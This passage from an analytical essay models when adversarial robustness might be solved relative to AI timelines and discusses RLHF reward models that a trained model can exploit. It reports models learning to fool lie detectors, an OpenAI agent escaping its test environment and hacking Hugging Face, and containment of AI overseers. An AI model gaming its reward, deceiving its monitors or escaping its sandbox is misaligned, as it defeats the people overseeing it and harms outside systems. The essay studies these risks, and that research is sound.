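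A fixed yearly chance also implies that someone will eventually succeed, which contradicts FAR.AI's 35% for "never". To allow for that, suppose there is a 65% chance that a solution exists and, if it does, a 3.3% chance each year that researchers find it. The chance of success is still 2% after one year and 10% after five, but it is slightly lower after 30 years, at 41%, and never exceeds 65%. Whether the problem is solvable at all therefore matters little to someone who expects transformative AI soon, but a great deal to someone who expects it in 50 or 100 years.

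The assumption of a tenfold speed-up makes the biggest difference in the short run and is also the most doubtful. The speed-up has to begin before transformative AI arrives and apply to robustness research in particular. Agents are already good at improving attacks but have so far done poorly at inventing training methods. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time or computing power, no matter how many agents plan them.

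### Faster attackers

The formula treats a solution as permanent, but attackers also benefit from AI. Let $b$ be the chance, each year, that someone breaks a solution that has worked until then. Over a long period, the share of time with a working solution is

$$\frac{p}{p+b} .$$

With both chances at 2%, defenders have a working solution half the time in the long run. After 30 years, the chance that one is in place is 35%, compared with 45% if solutions never broke.

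If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the long-run share is still 50% but is reached sooner. If AI speeds up attackers alone, $b$ rises to 20% and the share falls to 9%. If it speeds up defenders alone, the share rises to 91%.

Attackers' speed matters less in the short run, because they can't break a solution that nobody has found yet. If both sides do ten years' worth of research in a single year, the chance of having a working solution at the end of that year is 17%, almost the same as the 18% if no solution were ever broken. So if transformative AI arrives early, the chance of finding a solution before then depends mainly on how fast defenders work, while the chance that robustness lasts depends on which side gains more from AI.

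### Current timeline forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather use on its own than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

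Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the yearly-chance model with $p$ at 2%, a year at that speed gives a 3.4% chance of a solution, far below the 18% for a tenfold speed-up.

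The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the spring, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. In November they shortened them sharply, because even their most aggressive model had put less than a 4% chance on a 1.7-fold acceleration by then. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors. The forecast deserves attention, but it could easily move by a year in the next three months.

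In September 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, Gleave gave a much later date. His median was about 14 years for AI that can do everything a medium-sized company does, though he thought five years was possible. He expects AI's skills to stay uneven. Models do well where data are plentiful or success is easy to specify, but running a company takes vague, long-term judgement, and people still learn from far fewer examples than models do. As long as people are better at something essential, organisations led by people who use AI will outcompete those made only of AI.

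The table applies the 2% yearly chance to these dates, counting from December 2026.

| Arrival date | At the past pace | At 1.7 times the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2% | 3% | 18% |
| 2030, Gleave's early possibility | 8% | 13% | 55% |
| 2039, Gleave's median | 23% | 36% | 93% |

Thirteen years of research at the past pace and one year at ten times that pace give similar chances of a solution, 23% and 18%. In this model, the chance depends on how much robustness research gets done before transformative AI arrives, which the number of years only roughly indicates.

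Someone who thought transformative AI was equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027 or 2039, and expected the 1.7-fold speed-up to continue, would get a chance of about 20%. This matches FAR.AI's 2023 figure only by coincidence, because the 2% was made up.

Gleave's dates may be too late for some abilities. He also gave a median of five to seven years for agents that could carry out a whole cyberattack as well as the best human experts, and thought two or three years possible. Less than a year later, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This suggests that his original median for such agents was too long, although one break-in doesn't prove that agents match the best experts, and running a company takes other skills.

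The forecast also depends on which milestone counts as transformative AI. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2027 but the economy changes only in the 2030s. The automated research done in between could help solve robustness, and this work would come before transformative AI if the milestone is economic change, but after it if the milestone is the automation of AI research. Choosing the economic milestone could therefore move many percentage points from "after" to "before" without changing any of the forecaster's beliefs about robustness.

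A reader of FAR.AI's essay argued that transformative AI may not be the right cutoff. For the risk of an AI takeover, the relevant moment is when an AI system first becomes able to seize control. That might happen when AI does a quarter of the economy's work, half a year after it does all of it, or never. For crime and war, the danger may grow gradually, with no single cutoff. This seems right, and it means that a defence could arrive before transformative AI and still be too late to prevent some of the harm.

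### AI overseers that a model can exploit

FAR.AI cares about timing mainly because many safety plans use one AI system to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main model then trains to get high scores from it. In a common version, training maximises

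$$R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction compares how likely the trained model and the original model are to give that answer. Its logarithm grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for doing so.

This training resembles an adversarial attack, because it searches for answers that another network scores highly. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some strange kind of answer, training will tend to find it, even if the main model has no bad intentions. FAR.AI rated several safety plans by how able the main system would be to exploit its AI helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

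| Safety plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Have AI help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitate human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Let an imitator consult copies of itself, then train on the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Use AI only to audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

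These ratings are subjective too. The safer plans also have limits. Imitation only reaches roughly human performance. An audit can reveal a dangerous system but can't fix it, and a developer who keeps adjusting the system until it passes is in effect training it to pass.

If a robustness solution arrives well before transformative AI, developers can build overseers that withstand this pressure. If it arrives only gradually or just in time, they will face many of the same problems, but mostly while people can still judge the AI's work and catch the overseer's mistakes. People could still miss subtle or rare failures.

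### Whether an overseer has to be robust

A reader of the essay objected that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model. It only has to be reliable on the kinds of answers the main model currently gives. If training exploits a weakness, people see the resulting answers in the next batch they review, and their feedback corrects the reward model. The main model can then be trained a little further before the next correction. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less of it.

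Gleave agreed that the reward model would probably become accurate with enough rounds of feedback, but he thought the number of rounds might be enormous if people had to correct most adversarial examples one by one. Researchers have trained networks directly against attacks for years and the networks are still vulnerable, so he saw no reason why RLHF's indirect version of this training would work better. He also expected superhuman models to need much more feedback, because RLHF would have to teach them new skills, while it currently brings out skills that a model already has.

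His main concern was that once training has mistakenly rewarded harmful behaviour, part of the model may work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection. The reader doubted that fooling a reward model would be dangerous at all. It might just make the product worse, which would give companies a good commercial reason to fix the problem, and they would do so early because even weak models can fool a reward model.

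A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) helps with the question of how much feedback it would take. Let $d$ be how far training has moved the main model from its starting point, and let $k$ be the number of equal stages, each with a freshly trained reward model. With fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$, the true quality of the model's answers is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d + \beta' \log k) .$$

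As $d$ grows, quality rises at first and then falls, because the model increasingly exploits the reward model's errors. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^{*} = k\, e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1} ,$$

which is proportional to $k$. Four rounds of feedback would therefore let training go four times as far as one round before it started doing harm, and the best achievable quality would be four times as high too.

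This supports the reader's view, since the amount of feedback grows only in proportion to progress. But the formula assumes that every round works as well as the first, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that it will fail if the stages become too short. Fresh feedback also doesn't remove every kind of error. For example, some answers score highly partly by luck, and choosing the highest-scoring answers will always favour them.

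An experiment three years later gave a more mixed result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a much larger model in place of human judges. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when they also trained on the feedback from all earlier rounds. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

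Wolf and colleagues also found that a main model often failed to recover from early exploitation if each round continued from an earlier round's model. Restarting from the original model each time avoided this but limited how far training could go. Gleave suggested something similar to the reader in 2023. A developer would train the main model against the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result, then return the main model to its last checkpoint before training again with the corrected reward model. The final model would then never have been rewarded for the behaviour that people rejected. Gleave expected this to require much more feedback, and suggested using the extra amount to measure the robustness tax.

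The experiment supports Gleave's view that early mistakes can persist, but it can't show whether they become dangerous, because a model that small doesn't scheme. Unlike real people, the stand-in for the human judges also couldn't be fooled, because it defined what counted as a good answer. The reader accepted from the start that RLHF needs people whom the AI can't trick.

FAR.AI has since tested lie detectors, which are networks meant to recognise deception, as overseers. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Gleave said that training models against these detectors made them much more honest in some set-ups, but in others the models learned to fool the detector. That left the developers worse off than before, because the models were still deceptive and the developers could no longer see it. The outcome depended partly on how freely the model could explore new behaviour during training and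 how strongly a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Larger detectors worked better, and larger main models didn't seem harder to catch, though Gleave called these findings preliminary.

The reader is probably right about ordinary products, where people can see most failures and correct them. Gleave's concern applies more to systems whose work people can't judge. If transformative AI arrives soon, developers may build such systems while overseers are still as exploitable as today's. They would then have to rely on careful training set-ups, frequent human feedback and tests that the model never trains against.

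### The period before systems can repair themselves

If transformative AI arrives before adversarial robustness is solved, powerful systems will be vulnerable for a while. Gleave expects these systems to eventually find a practical solution, if one exists, and repair themselves. Until then, developers have to protect them from outsiders and protect AI overseers from the systems they oversee.

FAR.AI thought protecting a system from outsiders was difficult but achievable. A developer could train it on a network with no outside connection, or in a closed environment with a short list of approved users. These measures don't protect the overseers, because they have to interact with the main system to oversee it. Developers can still limit what the main system learns about the overseers and use several that work in different ways, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all.

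The break-in at Hugging Face shows that isolation also has to stop attacks that start inside it. Gleave pointed out that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and he argued that ordinary good security is no longer enough to contain AI agents. A short timeline makes this worse, because companies would have to improve their security while building the systems that test it.

Vulnerability could also be useful during this period. Another reader suggested that investigators might be able to jailbreak an AI system into admitting that it had secretly hacked a server. Gleave agreed that such tests could give an early warning, but he expected the opportunity to be short, since a system capable enough to be dangerous and deceptive might soon be able to remove its own weaknesses.

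### If the problem is never solved

Without a solution, even an AI system with good intentions is unsafe if someone can trick it into acting against its users. States would have strong reasons to attack each other's systems, and they could use AI to do it. FAR.AI expects states to look for protection outside the technology.

One possibility is deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Deterring cyberattacks is less stable than nuclear deterrence because many groups can launch a cyberattack, while only a few states have nuclear weapons. It is also often hard to prove who launched a cyberattack, whereas states can usually detect where a missile came from.

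Governments could also agree not to attack, as they do in arms control treaties. AI systems might be able to alter themselves so that they can't attack anyone who has signed, but the other parties would need a way to check that they had done so. Or one system could get far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others, which would avoid constant conflict but concentrate a dangerous amount of power. To reduce that danger, the countries able to build such a system might build one together. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which never took effect, is a partial precedent. It would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology.

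Negotiating and verifying agreements like these usually takes years, so if transformative AI arrives in 2027, governments would have to start negotiating well before anyone knows whether a technical solution exists.
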